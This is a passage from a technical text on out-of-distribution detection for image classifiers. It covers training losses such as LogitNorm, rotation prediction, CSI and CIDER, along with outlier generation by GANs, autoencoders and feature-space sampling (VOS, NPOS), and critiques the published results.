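Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, measured the length of the logit vector, $\lVert z\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k z_k^2}$, in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It averaged 12.8 for familiar images and 10.9 for house numbers, so training had lengthened the logits of both. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by this length before computing the loss:

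$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

Doubling the logits now also doubles $\lVert z\rVert$, so the loss stays the same and only the direction of the vector matters. The constant τ sets the scale of the normalized logits. With τ = 1 and ten classes, the loss cannot fall below about 0.80, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10 and tuned τ with Gaussian noise as validation outliers.

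This removes the incentive to lengthen the logits, but that doesn't fully explain why detection improves. With τ = 0.04, the normalised logits have a length of 25, so the softmax inside the loss can still assign one class a probability close to 1. After training, MSP uses the original logits, whose length the loss does not determine. That length averaged 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for house numbers. With ten classes, logits of these lengths limit MSP to at most 35% and 16% respectively, so MSP separates the two groups largely by length.

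The scaling argument does not explain why outliers have shorter logits. This may be because each gradient step on the logits is now perpendicular to the logit vector and so lengthens it slightly. Only familiar inputs receive such steps, while weight decay tends to shrink the logits of all inputs. Short logits alone are not enough to improve detection. When Wei and colleagues penalised logit length directly, the average lengths were 1.90 and 1.74, and FPR95 rose to 57.6%, from 49.5% with ordinary training.

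They also tested LogitNorm with several detection scores, including GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients. The table gives average FPR95 on six test sets:

| Score | CIFAR-10, ordinary → LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, ordinary → LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.5% → 15.7% | 79.8% → 58.4% |
| ODIN | 40.3% → 13.0% | 70.7% → 58.1% |
| Energy | 26.8% → 19.1% | 70.9% → 65.5% |
| GradNorm | 59.0% → 17.8% | 87.0% → 61.9% |

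Using MSP for both networks exaggerates the benefit, because MSP is a poor score for an ordinary network. If each network uses its best score, the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 34 points to 14, which is still substantial. The test sets contain textures, house numbers and scenes, so these results don't show whether LogitNorm helps with near outliers. For CIFAR-100, LogitNorm barely changed the MSP result on the Places365 scenes (80.2% compared with 81.1%).

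### Predicting rotations

A network may recognise a zebra by its stripes without learning anything about its shape. Stripes alone don't reveal whether the picture is upside down, so predicting its rotation forces the network to learn more. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, add an output that predicts whether a picture has been turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The loss is

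$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\sum_{r\in\{0°,90°,180°,270°\}} \log q_r(R_r x)$$

where $R_r x$ is the picture turned by r, and $q_r$ is the probability the network gives to that rotation. The detector turns the picture itself, so it knows the right answer and can compute the rotation loss on new inputs too. If the network gives each correct rotation a probability of 0.97, the average loss is 0.03. If it can only guess among the four, the loss is 1.39.

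The detection score combines this average with the divergence KL(U‖p) between the uniform distribution and the class prediction. The paper adds the two, but an unfamiliar input should raise the rotation loss and lower the divergence. An anomaly score should therefore subtract the divergence, so the published formula probably has a sign error.

For CIFAR-10, the average AUROC on eight test sets rose from 91.4% with the MSP baseline to 96.2%. The improvement was large for textures (87.9% to 97.4%) and house numbers (91.9% to 98.9%), but smaller for CIFAR-100 images (87.2% to 90.9%). With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 45.4% to 8.9% for textures, but only from 45.9% to 44.9% for CIFAR-100. This difference is expected, because the network has to guess the rotation of a close-up of gravel, which has no right way up, while a network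 trained on dogs may well predict the rotation of a fox correctly. Because the comparison changed both the training and the score, it doesn't show whether the class predictions themselves became better at revealing outliers.

The method did better on near outliers when the familiar data were a single class. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one network on each CIFAR-10 class and used the other nine classes as outliers. Predicting rotations and small translations gave an average AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a network trained to separate the class from real outliers. Combining the two approaches gave 95.6%.

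### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss trains the network to give similar embeddings (vectors of features) to altered copies of the same picture, and different embeddings to other pictures. If z and z⁺ are the embeddings of two copies, the loss for z is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z')/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and the sum covers all the other embeddings in the batch. Because the network has to tell individual pictures apart, it has a reason to keep details that a classifier could discard.

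Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, short for "contrasting shifted instances", treat a rotated copy as a different picture. A cat turned by 90° thus acts as a rough stand-in for an outlier, and the loss pushes its embedding away from that of the upright cat. A second loss predicts the rotation. Without class labels, the main part of the detection score is

$$\max_m\, \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x_m),z(x)\big)\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

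which is high if the input resembles some training picture $x_m$ and has a long embedding. The full score combines this over all four rotations and adds the rotation predictions. Tack and colleagues suggest that training lengthens familiar embeddings because this lowers the loss. But cosine similarity does not depend on length, so the loss leaves the length undetermined here too, as in LogitNorm.

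With one CIFAR-10 class as the familiar data, a plain contrastive loss had an average AUROC of 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as the same picture lowered this to 76.5%, while treating them as different pictures and adding rotation prediction raised it to 94.3%. The best alteration depends on the data. On a set of textures that look much the same at any angle, rotation made detection worse than the plain contrastive loss, while adding noise improved it. Tack and colleagues also tried using real outliers as additional pictures to contrast, but this hurt detection. They attribute this to the loss also having to separate the outliers from one another.

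With class labels, the loss instead pulls together pictures that share both a class and a rotation, which makes 40 groups for CIFAR-10. Tack and colleagues then train a linear classifier on the embeddings and use MSP as the score. For CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| Outliers | Ordinary training | Contrastive loss with class labels | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 88.6% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.8% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
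| ImageNet, corrected resizing | 87.4% | 90.5% | 92.4% |

Using the rotations improved results by about two points on the two harder datasets but made no difference on house numbers. Averaging the predictions over four rotated copies of each image raised the CIFAR-100 result to 92.2% but took four times the computation.

The ImageNet pictures needed correcting because the widely used versions of two test sets contained resizing artefacts that made their images easy to detect. CSI's advantage over ordinary training was 7.9 points on the original ImageNet pictures and 5.0 on the corrected ones. DeVries and Taylor tested on the same family of resized images, so their results may also be inflated.

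CIDER, from *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022), arranges embeddings by class on the surface of a sphere. Each class has a prototype $\mu_c$, a direction around which its pictures should gather. Lu and colleagues describe CIDER as building on SIREN, which models each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a Gaussian on a sphere. If all classes are equally concentrated, the probability of class c is

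$$p(c\mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\mu_c\cdot z}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\kappa\,\mu_j\cdot z}}$$

where κ is the concentration. Raising this probability for the correct class draws its pictures towards the prototype. CIDER pairs a compactness loss, which has this purpose, with a dispersion loss that widens the angles between prototypes. On a circle, three prototypes would end up 120° apart, each with a tight cluster around it. This suits detection scores based on distance, because an outlier between the clusters is far from all the familiar data. The CIDER paper reports strong results on common benchmarks, including large ones.

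Compact classes leave more empty space on the sphere, but neither loss determines where an outlier will be embedded. If the network treats a fox as a dog, the fox's embedding will fall within the dog cluster. Tightening that cluster could even hurt detection by removing the small differences between the fox and the dogs.

### Comparison with post-hoc scores

Most of these experiments compare a new loss with the MSP of an ordinary network. Retraining is worthwhile only if it also beats a good post-hoc score, and the best such score depends on the network. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on small convolutional networks (VGG-13) and on vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights. They trained the networks on four datasets with three methods, including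 DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch.

On the convolutional networks, learned confidence was among the best scores for finding misclassified familiar images. This fits its loss, which trains the branch to predict errors. Post-hoc scores most often did best on outliers, with energy and the largest logit best on the nearest outliers and scores based on feature geometry best on far ones. On the transformers, most of the leading scores for outliers measure how poorly a low-dimensional model of the training features reconstructs the input's features.

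These results weaken the case for using c as the detection score, but training with the branch could still improve the network for other scores. The study doesn't show whether it does, because it ranked scores only within each training method. Its outliers were scenes, textures and house numbers, so even the "near" group had none as close to the training data as CIFAR-100 is to CIFAR-10. It did not test LogitNorm, rotation prediction, CSI or CIDER.

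Newer training recipes can also change how well post-hoc scores work. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No post-hoc score was best for all 56 networks. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy, from adversarially trained networks up to those trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe. It then fell slightly for more accurate networks trained with strong regularisation such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice training images.

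An auxiliary loss has more room to improve on a weaker post-hoc baseline, but it won't necessarily do so. In the 2023 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, outlier-free training had an advantage on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet-1K. The evidence therefore favours trying several post-hoc scores on a large modern classifier before retraining it with one of these losses.

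## Generating boundary examples with an adversarial network

A researcher without a suitable collection of outliers can generate them from the labelled data and train the classifier on them, as Lee and colleagues proposed in 2017. Their generator is meant to produce boundary examples, which lie just outside the region that familiar inputs occupy.

The method adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). In a GAN, one network, the generator G, turns a vector of random numbers into an artificial picture, and another, the discriminator d, estimates the probability that a picture is real. Training the discriminator raises d on real pictures and lowers it on generated ones, while training the generator changes its pictures so that d rises on them. The best discriminator is the ratio r of the earlier sections,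 with λ = 1 and the generator as the source of outliers. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes it as the local balance between the densities of real and generated pictures. Against this discriminator, the generator's loss is lowest only when its pictures have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. An ordinary GAN therefore learns to produce familiar inputs, so Lee and colleagues had to change its objective to get outliers.

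### The joint objective

Lee and colleagues train a classifier, a generator and a discriminator together:

$$\min_G\,\max_d\,\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[\log d(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-d(x))\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The KL term is the confidence loss's penalty for predictions that differ from the uniform distribution, applied to generated images instead of collected outliers. The last two terms are the standard GAN loss.

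The classifier lowers the KL term by making its predictions on the generated pictures more uniform, and the generator lowers it by producing pictures on which the predictions are already close to uniform. The KL term therefore pushes the generator away from typical cats and dogs, because the classifier is confident about those. The GAN loss pulls the generator back towards the data, because the discriminator easily rejects pictures that look nothing like the data.

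An invented example with three classes and β = 1 shows how the two forces balance. The generator's cost for one picture is β times the KL penalty plus log(1 − d), and lower is better:

| Generated picture | d | KL penalty | log(1 − d) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.50 | 1.30 | −0.69 | 0.61 |
| Distorted, cat-like shape | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| Random noise | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

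The distorted shape has the lowest loss, as Lee and colleagues intended. With β = 0.1, however, the loss falls to −0.56 for the ordinary cat and only to −0.35 for the distorted shape, so minimizing it would favor generating ordinary cats. The method therefore depends on choosing β well.

Lee and colleagues justify the KL term by treating the classifier's confidence as a rough measure of how densely the data cover a region. This works only if the classifier is already unsure about everything outside the data. An ordinary classifier is mostly unsure about inputs between classes, such as a picture halfway between a cat and a dog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020), which reuses the objective for driving, describes the generated samples as lying on the classifier's decision boundary, which is different from the outer edge of the data. A strange cat that looks even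 less like a dog than usual may be far outside the data and still get a confident prediction.

### One round of training

Each round updates the three networks in turn, using batches of 64 or 128 pictures.

The algorithm updates the discriminator first. It generates a batch of pictures, draws an equal number from the training set, and takes a gradient step that raises log d on the real pictures and log(1 − d) on the generated ones.

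Next, the algorithm generates a new batch and updates the generator while keeping the other two networks fixed. The gradient passes back through both networks to the generator's weights. For the ordinary cat picture in the table, the classifier's part of the gradient changes the picture to lower the classifier's confidence in "cat", while the discriminator's part changes it to look more like a training picture.

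The last step of each round trains the classifier on the confidence loss, using a labelled batch for the classification term and a generated batch for the KL penalty on non-uniform predictions. The classifier's predictions on generated pictures become more uniform, which lowers this penalty. The generator is then freer in the next round to move towards the data, where its pictures will again produce confident predictions.

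The pull towards the data is weakest for the generated pictures that the discriminator rates least likely to be real, which are the ones that most need to change. The derivative of log(1 − d) with respect to the discriminator's logit is −d, so its size is 0.5 for a picture with d = 0.5 but only 0.01 for one with d = 0.01. *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (2016) notes that Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this term with −log d in practice, to strengthen the gradient early in training. Lee and colleagues' published algorithm keeps log(1 − d).

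The discriminator's step increases the objective, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to state that the algorithm must converge because it steadily decreases the objective. Alternating between minimising and maximising can fail to converge. Suppose the objective is uv, and each round moves v uphill and then u downhill with a step size of 0.5. Starting from u = 1 and v = 0, the pair (u, v) reaches (0.31, 0.88) after two rounds and (−1.02, 0.11) after six, and it keeps circling the solution at (0, 0) without converging.

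Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the original GAN converges, but their proof assumes strong conditions. *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* lists these as networks with sufficient capacity and an oracle that supplies the best discriminator. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that the proof updates the generator and discriminator directly as functions, whereas real training adjusts their weights.

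### What ideal networks would generate

Even if training converged, the generator might not produce boundary examples. Suppose there are three classes, β = 1, and the familiar data are unambiguous and have a sharp edge. We can then compare two generators, each paired with the best possible classifier and discriminator.

If the generator produces only pictures outside the data, the classifier can assign probability 1 to the correct class for every familiar picture and equal probability to every class for every generated one. The discriminator can also separate the two groups perfectly. All four terms of the objective are then zero.

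If the generator copies the familiar data exactly, the classifier's best prediction is 2/3 for the correct class and 1/6 for each of the others, as with the plush cat earlier. This makes the classification loss 0.41 and the KL penalty 0.23. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything, so the GAN terms add up to −1.39 and the whole objective is −0.75. The generator minimises the objective, so it will favour copying the data, which gives a lower value than producing outliers. With ten classes, this is true for every β up to 2, the largest value Lee and colleagues tried.

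The ideal objective also doesn't reward outliers near the data more than distant ones, because a perfect discriminator gives d = 0 to everything outside the data. The method favours nearby outliers only if the discriminator is imperfect and gives somewhat higher values to pictures that resemble the training set. Real discriminators are imperfect, so the method could still produce useful outliers, but the objective alone is not a reason to expect them.

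Published images fit this analysis. When Lee and colleagues applied the modified GAN to handwritten digits, some of its output still looked like new digits. In *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) trained it on handwritten characters and got complete characters much like the real ones.

### Outliers near the data

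The case for training on boundary examples depends on three claims: that outliers near the data are more useful for training the classifier than distant ones, that the generator produces examples along the whole boundary, and that a classifier with low confidence at the boundary will also have low confidence everywhere beyond it.

Lee and colleagues used a two-dimensional example to illustrate the value of outliers near the familiar data. They drew two classes from Gaussian distributions and trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on the confidence loss. With 100 outliers drawn from a box spanning −50 to 50 on each axis, the network remained overconfident in areas around the familiar data. When the 100 outliers came from a narrower box, spanning −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the familiar data within the wider box.

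The narrow box has less than a sixth of the wide one's area, so its outliers were more than six times as dense around the data. Lee and colleagues expected that enough outliers from the wide box would have the same effect. In ten dimensions, the wide box would have about 9,500 times the narrow one's volume, which strengthens the case for keeping outliers close to the data. But the narrow box's volume also grows with dimension, so 100 points would soon be too few to cover even that box.

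On real data, Hendrycks and colleagues found mixed evidence that outliers close to the familiar data improve detection. In their text experiments, preprocessing the outliers to look more like the familiar data improved detection significantly, because it removed superficial cues that separated the two. Giving difficult image outliers more weight improved detection on the hardest test outliers but made it slightly worse on noise. Adding noise to familiar images, which produces outliers very close to the data, didn't help, because the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern. Nearby outliers can therefore help, but the benefit depends on how they differ from the data.

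### Finding the whole boundary

Lee and colleagues trained the generator on a mixture of two Gaussians to show that it finds the boundary of the data. An ordinary GAN placed its samples where the data were dense, while theirs placed them around the edge. But they had first trained the classifier on outliers drawn at random from a surrounding box, and they kept it fixed while the generator learned. The classifier's output therefore already gave the generator information about where the data ended.

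In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this assumes we already have the outliers the generator is supposed to discover. They repeated the two-dimensional experiment without pretraining the classifier. After much tuning, the generated samples lay close to the data, but they varied little and covered only part of the boundary. The same group later found incomplete coverage in three dimensions, using two classes on opposite parts of a sphere.

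They attribute this to the loss, which rewards samples on which the classifier is unsure but doesn't require them to surround the data. In their two-dimensional example, the classes were centred at −10 and 10 on the horizontal axis, so an ordinary classifier would be unsure midway between them and confident to the left of the left-hand class. The KL term would therefore draw early samples towards the middle, although the classifier also needs outliers on the far left. Images can differ from the data in many more directions, so surrounding the data is probably harder still.

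Lee and colleagues considered adding a "pull-away term" to make the generated pictures more varied. The term is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of pictures, so lowering it makes them less alike. It helped on most test sets, but they left it out of the main method because the gains were small or inconsistent. Even a varied set of pictures can leave much of the boundary uncovered.

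### Confidence beyond the boundary

Vernekar and colleagues also tested whether low confidence spreads outwards. They placed training outliers close around both classes without using a generator, then tested the classifier across the wide box from −50 to 50. It gave highly confident predictions for many points far from the data. Changing the number of hidden units or the input dimension gave similar results, but replacing ReLUs with sigmoid units made the problem less extreme.

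This seems to contradict the narrow-box experiment of Lee and colleagues, in which confidence stayed low even far from the data. One difference is that Lee and colleagues scattered their outliers through a whole box around the data, which gave the network examples at many distances. Vernekar and colleagues used outliers only near the edge of the data, as a successful boundary generator would, so their result is the better test of the claim, although both experiments are simple two-dimensional demonstrations.

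Vernekar and colleagues base their theoretical argument on *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), whose theorem applies to unbounded inputs. They concede that it doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, but their experiment shows that high-confidence predictions can also arise at moderate distances from the data. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) likewise note that training on generated or collected outliers can't guarantee low confidence far from the data.

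Vernekar and colleagues recommend putting the generated outliers in a separate "none" class. A uniform prediction requires all the logits to stay equal as the input moves away from the data, and small differences in how fast they grow eventually favour one class. With a none class, the network can instead be confident that a distant input is an outlier. In their experiment, this classifier labelled the distant points as outliers, although they had no proof that training would always produce this result. When the training outliers filled the whole wide box, the uniform penalty and the none class worked equally well.

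Lee and colleagues had tried and rejected a "none" class. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with house numbers as the outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the classifier with the "none" class detected no scene photographs, while the one with the uniform penalty detected 10.5%. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the generated outliers in that test followed the boundary poorly, but the test used real images of house numbers. Those images don't surround the CIFAR-10 data either, so poor coverage of the boundary may still explain the result.

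### Results on images

Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer VGGNet as the image classifier, together with a convolutional GAN. The table shows the share of outliers the classifier rejected when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. The scenes come from the LSUN dataset.

| Familiar data | Outliers | Ordinary training | Joint training | With pull-away term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% | 92.3% |
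| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | scenes | 46.3% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 25.4% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | scenes | 14.0% | 39.1% | 49.1% |

Joint training made the house-number classifier nearly perfect on two of its three test sets. The gains were smaller for the CIFAR-10 classifier, which still accepted 60.9% of the scenes. The pull-away term raised the rejection rate for scenes by ten points but roughly halved it for house numbers.

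The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was a very weak baseline. Its AUROC on scenes was 40.7%, which is worse than chance, and joint training raised it to 75.1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already measured an AUROC of 95% with MSP on another collection of scenes, using a different network. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting a fault in this baseline.

Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier with samples from an ordinary GAN, which should only imitate the data. This often improved detection, perhaps because the GAN imitates the data imperfectly and generates some images just outside it. The joint method did better in every case, so the modified objective seems to help further.

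These results are hard to apply in practice because an operator who doesn't know what outliers to expect can't tune the settings as Lee and colleagues did. As in their tests with real outliers, they used images from each outlier dataset to choose among 126 combinations of settings, then reported the best test result for each method. The generator never trained on the test outliers, but the settings could differ for each outlier dataset.

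### A rerun with default settings

In the Outlier Exposure (OE) study, Hendrycks and colleagues retested the method without this advantage. They used the published code with its default settings and tested one network on all the outlier datasets. They then fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real outliers. The table's false positive rates use the reversed convention, so the false positives are *familiar* images.

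| Familiar data | Measure | Ordinary network | With GAN | With GAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | False positive rate | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | False positive rate | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN improved the AUROC slightly but increased the false positive rate by five points. This can happen because the false positive rate is measured at a threshold that depends on the outliers that are hardest to detect. The GAN improved the ranking on average but made those outliers harder to separate from familiar images. Training on real outliers then improved both measures by much more than the GAN had changed them.

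The experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues is strong evidence against using the method as published when the test outliers are unknown. It doesn't refute Lee and colleagues' results, because they tuned their settings for each test set. The experiment also used a WideResNet, for which the default settings may be unsuitable. It doesn't show that boundary examples are useless, since Hendrycks and colleagues didn't check whether the GAN had produced any.

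The last column doesn't directly compare the GAN with OE either, because that network trained on both kinds of outlier. In the main OE experiment, a narrower WideResNet without a GAN did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 9.5%. The GAN therefore had no visible benefit when real outliers were available. Hendrycks and colleagues did not try the method on larger images or text, because this type of GAN could not generate them reliably.

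### Generating confident mistakes

Sricharan and Srivastava proposed ConfGAN, whose generator learns to produce images that lie outside the data but that the classifier labels with high confidence. The classifier then learns to give uncertain predictions on these images. ConfGAN's generator raises the KL term that the classifier is trained to lower, whereas in Lee and colleagues' method both networks lower it.

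For the generator, they reverse the order of the two distributions in the penalty and maximise

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,U) + \log(1-d(x))$$

The KL term is large for a confident prediction, and log(1 − d) is largest when the discriminator assigns a near-zero probability to the image being from the training set. Reversing the order of the KL arguments also limits the reward, because KL(p‖U) can't exceed log K, whereas KL(U‖p) grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. The classifier still minimises KL(U‖p), which Sricharan and Srivastava chose for its stronger gradients.

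This approach doesn't assume that low confidence spreads outwards, because the generator can search for overconfident predictions anywhere. But nothing in the generator's objective keeps the images realistic or close to the data. The generator could also keep moving from one mistake to the next, since the classifier may become overconfident elsewhere while correcting its latest error.

The pictures ConfGAN generated from handwritten characters looked like well-formed fragments of characters. With clothing as the test outliers, ConfGAN clearly beat the boundary method and did almost as well as a classifier trained on the clothing itself. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, ConfGAN's average AUROC on house numbers, ImageNet pictures and scenes was about 12% higher than the boundary method's. Sricharan and Srivastava don't explain how they chose β, which was 1 for the characters and 0.1 for CIFAR-10,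 so it is unclear how much of the advantage depends on tuning.

### Outliers from an autoencoder

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) generates outliers with a conditional variational autoencoder instead of adversarial training. An encoder compresses each picture into a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from its class label and the code. If the code has eight numbers, the pictures the decoder can produce for each class form an eight-dimensional surface within the 784-dimensional space of 28-by-28-pixel pictures. Outliers can lie off this surface, or on it at points decoded from unusual codes.

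To leave the surface, the method takes a training picture x and computes the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each pixel changes with each number in the code. It then picks a random unit vector v at right angles to all of these changes and forms

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon v, \qquad 0.1 \le \varepsilon \le 1$$

To generate outliers, the method fits a Gaussian to the codes of each class and finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of them. It then decodes random points on the ellipsoid's surface, which gives unusual members of the class. The classifier assigns all the generated pictures to a "none" class.

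Starting from every training picture makes the outliers more varied than the GAN's, but it doesn't ensure that they are outliers in the intended sense. Even with ε = 1, the average change per pixel is only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise this faint doesn't change which digit the picture shows, so this part of the training teaches the classifier to reject inputs with a covariate shift. Points on the ellipsoid may also decode to rare but valid digits.

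The tests used handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images:

| Familiar data | Outliers | Ordinary network, MSP | GAN method | Autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | clothing | 1.6% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Digits | handwritten letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Clothing | digits | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
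| Digits 0–4 | digits 5–9 | 18.2% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| Five types of clothing | five other types | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |

The GAN method was worse than an ordinary network in four of these five tests, which supports the doubts about its coverage. The autoencoder method was far better in four, but it did worst on the unseen digits, which are the kind of near outlier that boundary examples should help to detect.

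Vernekar and colleagues tuned their method on printed letters for the digit classifier and on handwritten letters for the clothing classifier. Some test outliers closely resemble these letters, so the method was not tested only on unfamiliar outliers. The GAN and autoencoder methods also differ in more than the outliers they generate, because the GAN method uses a uniform penalty and the autoencoder method uses a none class. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from better outliers.

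With 784 pixels and a code of eight numbers, there are 776 independent directions off the surface at every training picture. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that sampling all of them thoroughly to cover the boundary would take too much computation. They found that a few samples were enough for their greyscale pictures, and left colour datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to future work.

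## Generating outliers in feature space and with diffusion models

Covering the boundary of an image dataset is hard mainly because images have so many pixels. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, while the last hidden layer of its classifier may output only 128 features, which training has already arranged by class. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore samples outliers in feature space instead of generating images. This also avoids training a GAN, which gave erratic results in the paper's tests. With the boundary GAN of Lee and colleagues, a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 37.3% of outliers, while a DenseNet accepted 83.7%.

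### Sampling from the tail of a Gaussian

VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, keeps a queue of recent features for each class, usually 1,000. From these it computes a mean $\mu_k$ for each class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. It then draws 10,000 points per class from the Gaussian $N(\mu_k, \Sigma)$ and keeps only the one with the lowest density. The network's final layer turns this point v into logits, as it would for a picture's features, and the logits give an energy E(v). A logistic loss trains the network to tell the energies of outliers from those of familiar inputs:

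$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1+e^{-\varphi(E(v))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[\log(1+e^{\varphi(E(x))})\big]$$

Here φ is a small network that converts the energy into a logit for "outlier", and its output is also the detection score. This loss has no margins to choose, unlike the hinge loss of Liu and colleagues.

Suppose a network has a single feature v. Cats are centred at 3 and dogs at −3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the logits are 2v for cat and −2v for dog. The least likely of 10,000 Gaussian draws typically lies about four standard deviations from the mean, so the virtual outlier for cats will be near −1 or near 7. With φ(E) = E + 4, the losses are:

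| Feature v | Energy | φ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (average cat) | −6.0 | −2.0 | 0.13 |
| −1 (outlier on the dogs' side) | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 7 (outlier on the far side) | −14.0 | −10.0 | 10.0 |

The network already handles the outlier between the classes well, but it gives the outlier at 7 a lower energy than the average cat. Adjusting the final layer can't fix this, because energy is a concave function of the features. A familiar point that lies between two outliers therefore always has at least as high an energy as one of them. Either φ must learn to flag both very high and very low energies, or training must move the features.

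The point at −1 is also a problem because it is only two standard deviations from the average dog, and about 2% of dogs lie there or beyond. If the class means were four apart instead of six, an outlier sampled from the cat class could land in the middle of the dogs, because VOS computes a sample's density only under the class it came from.

With more features, a random draw is less likely to lie in the direction of another class, but the least likely draw is also less extreme relative to a typical one. In 128 dimensions, small deviations add up, so a typical draw lies about 11.3 standard deviations from the mean. The least likely of 10,000 draws lies about 14 standard deviations from the mean, only a quarter farther.

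Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a scene and classify each one. A street scene can contain familiar cars and an unfamiliar moose, so one score for the whole picture would be of little use. They trained a detector on Berkeley DeepDrive, driving scenes with ten categories such as pedestrian, truck and traffic light, and tested it on COCO pictures that contained none of those categories. VOS accepted 44.3% of the unfamiliar objects, compared with 60.1% for the energy score of an ordinary detector and 57.0% for the GAN method. The rate rose to 54.3% when they replaced the logistic loss with energy margins, and to 53.0% when they instead assigned the virtual outliers to a none class.

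### Nearest neighbours instead of a Gaussian

Real features may not follow a Gaussian distribution, so *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fitted density with distances between training examples. Its method, NPOS, measures the distance from each training feature to its k-th nearest neighbour and treats the features with the largest distances as the boundary. It adds Gaussian noise to each of these several times and keeps the noisy copy farthest from the training data by the same measure.

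For example, suppose five cats have features 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, and k is 1. The cat at 7 is the most isolated, with its nearest neighbour 4 away. If adding noise to 7 gives 6, 7.5 and 9, these points are 1, 0.5 and 2 from the nearest cat, so NPOS keeps 9, the farthest.

A small network φ then learns to separate the sampled points from familiar features. NPOS scores an input without φ, using the largest softmax probability computed from the similarity between the input's features and a prototype for each class. If the algorithm treats the sampled points as constants, they can influence the score only by training φ, whose gradient then moves the familiar features.

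NPOS also uses a different classification loss, which gathers each class tightly around its prototype. Tao and colleagues tested how much this contributes by fine-tuning CLIP, the pretrained image-text model, on 100 ImageNet classes. The average FPR95 on four test sets was:

| Classification loss | VOS sampling | NPOS sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 19.2% | 17.9% |
| Compact classes | 15.1% | 5.8% |

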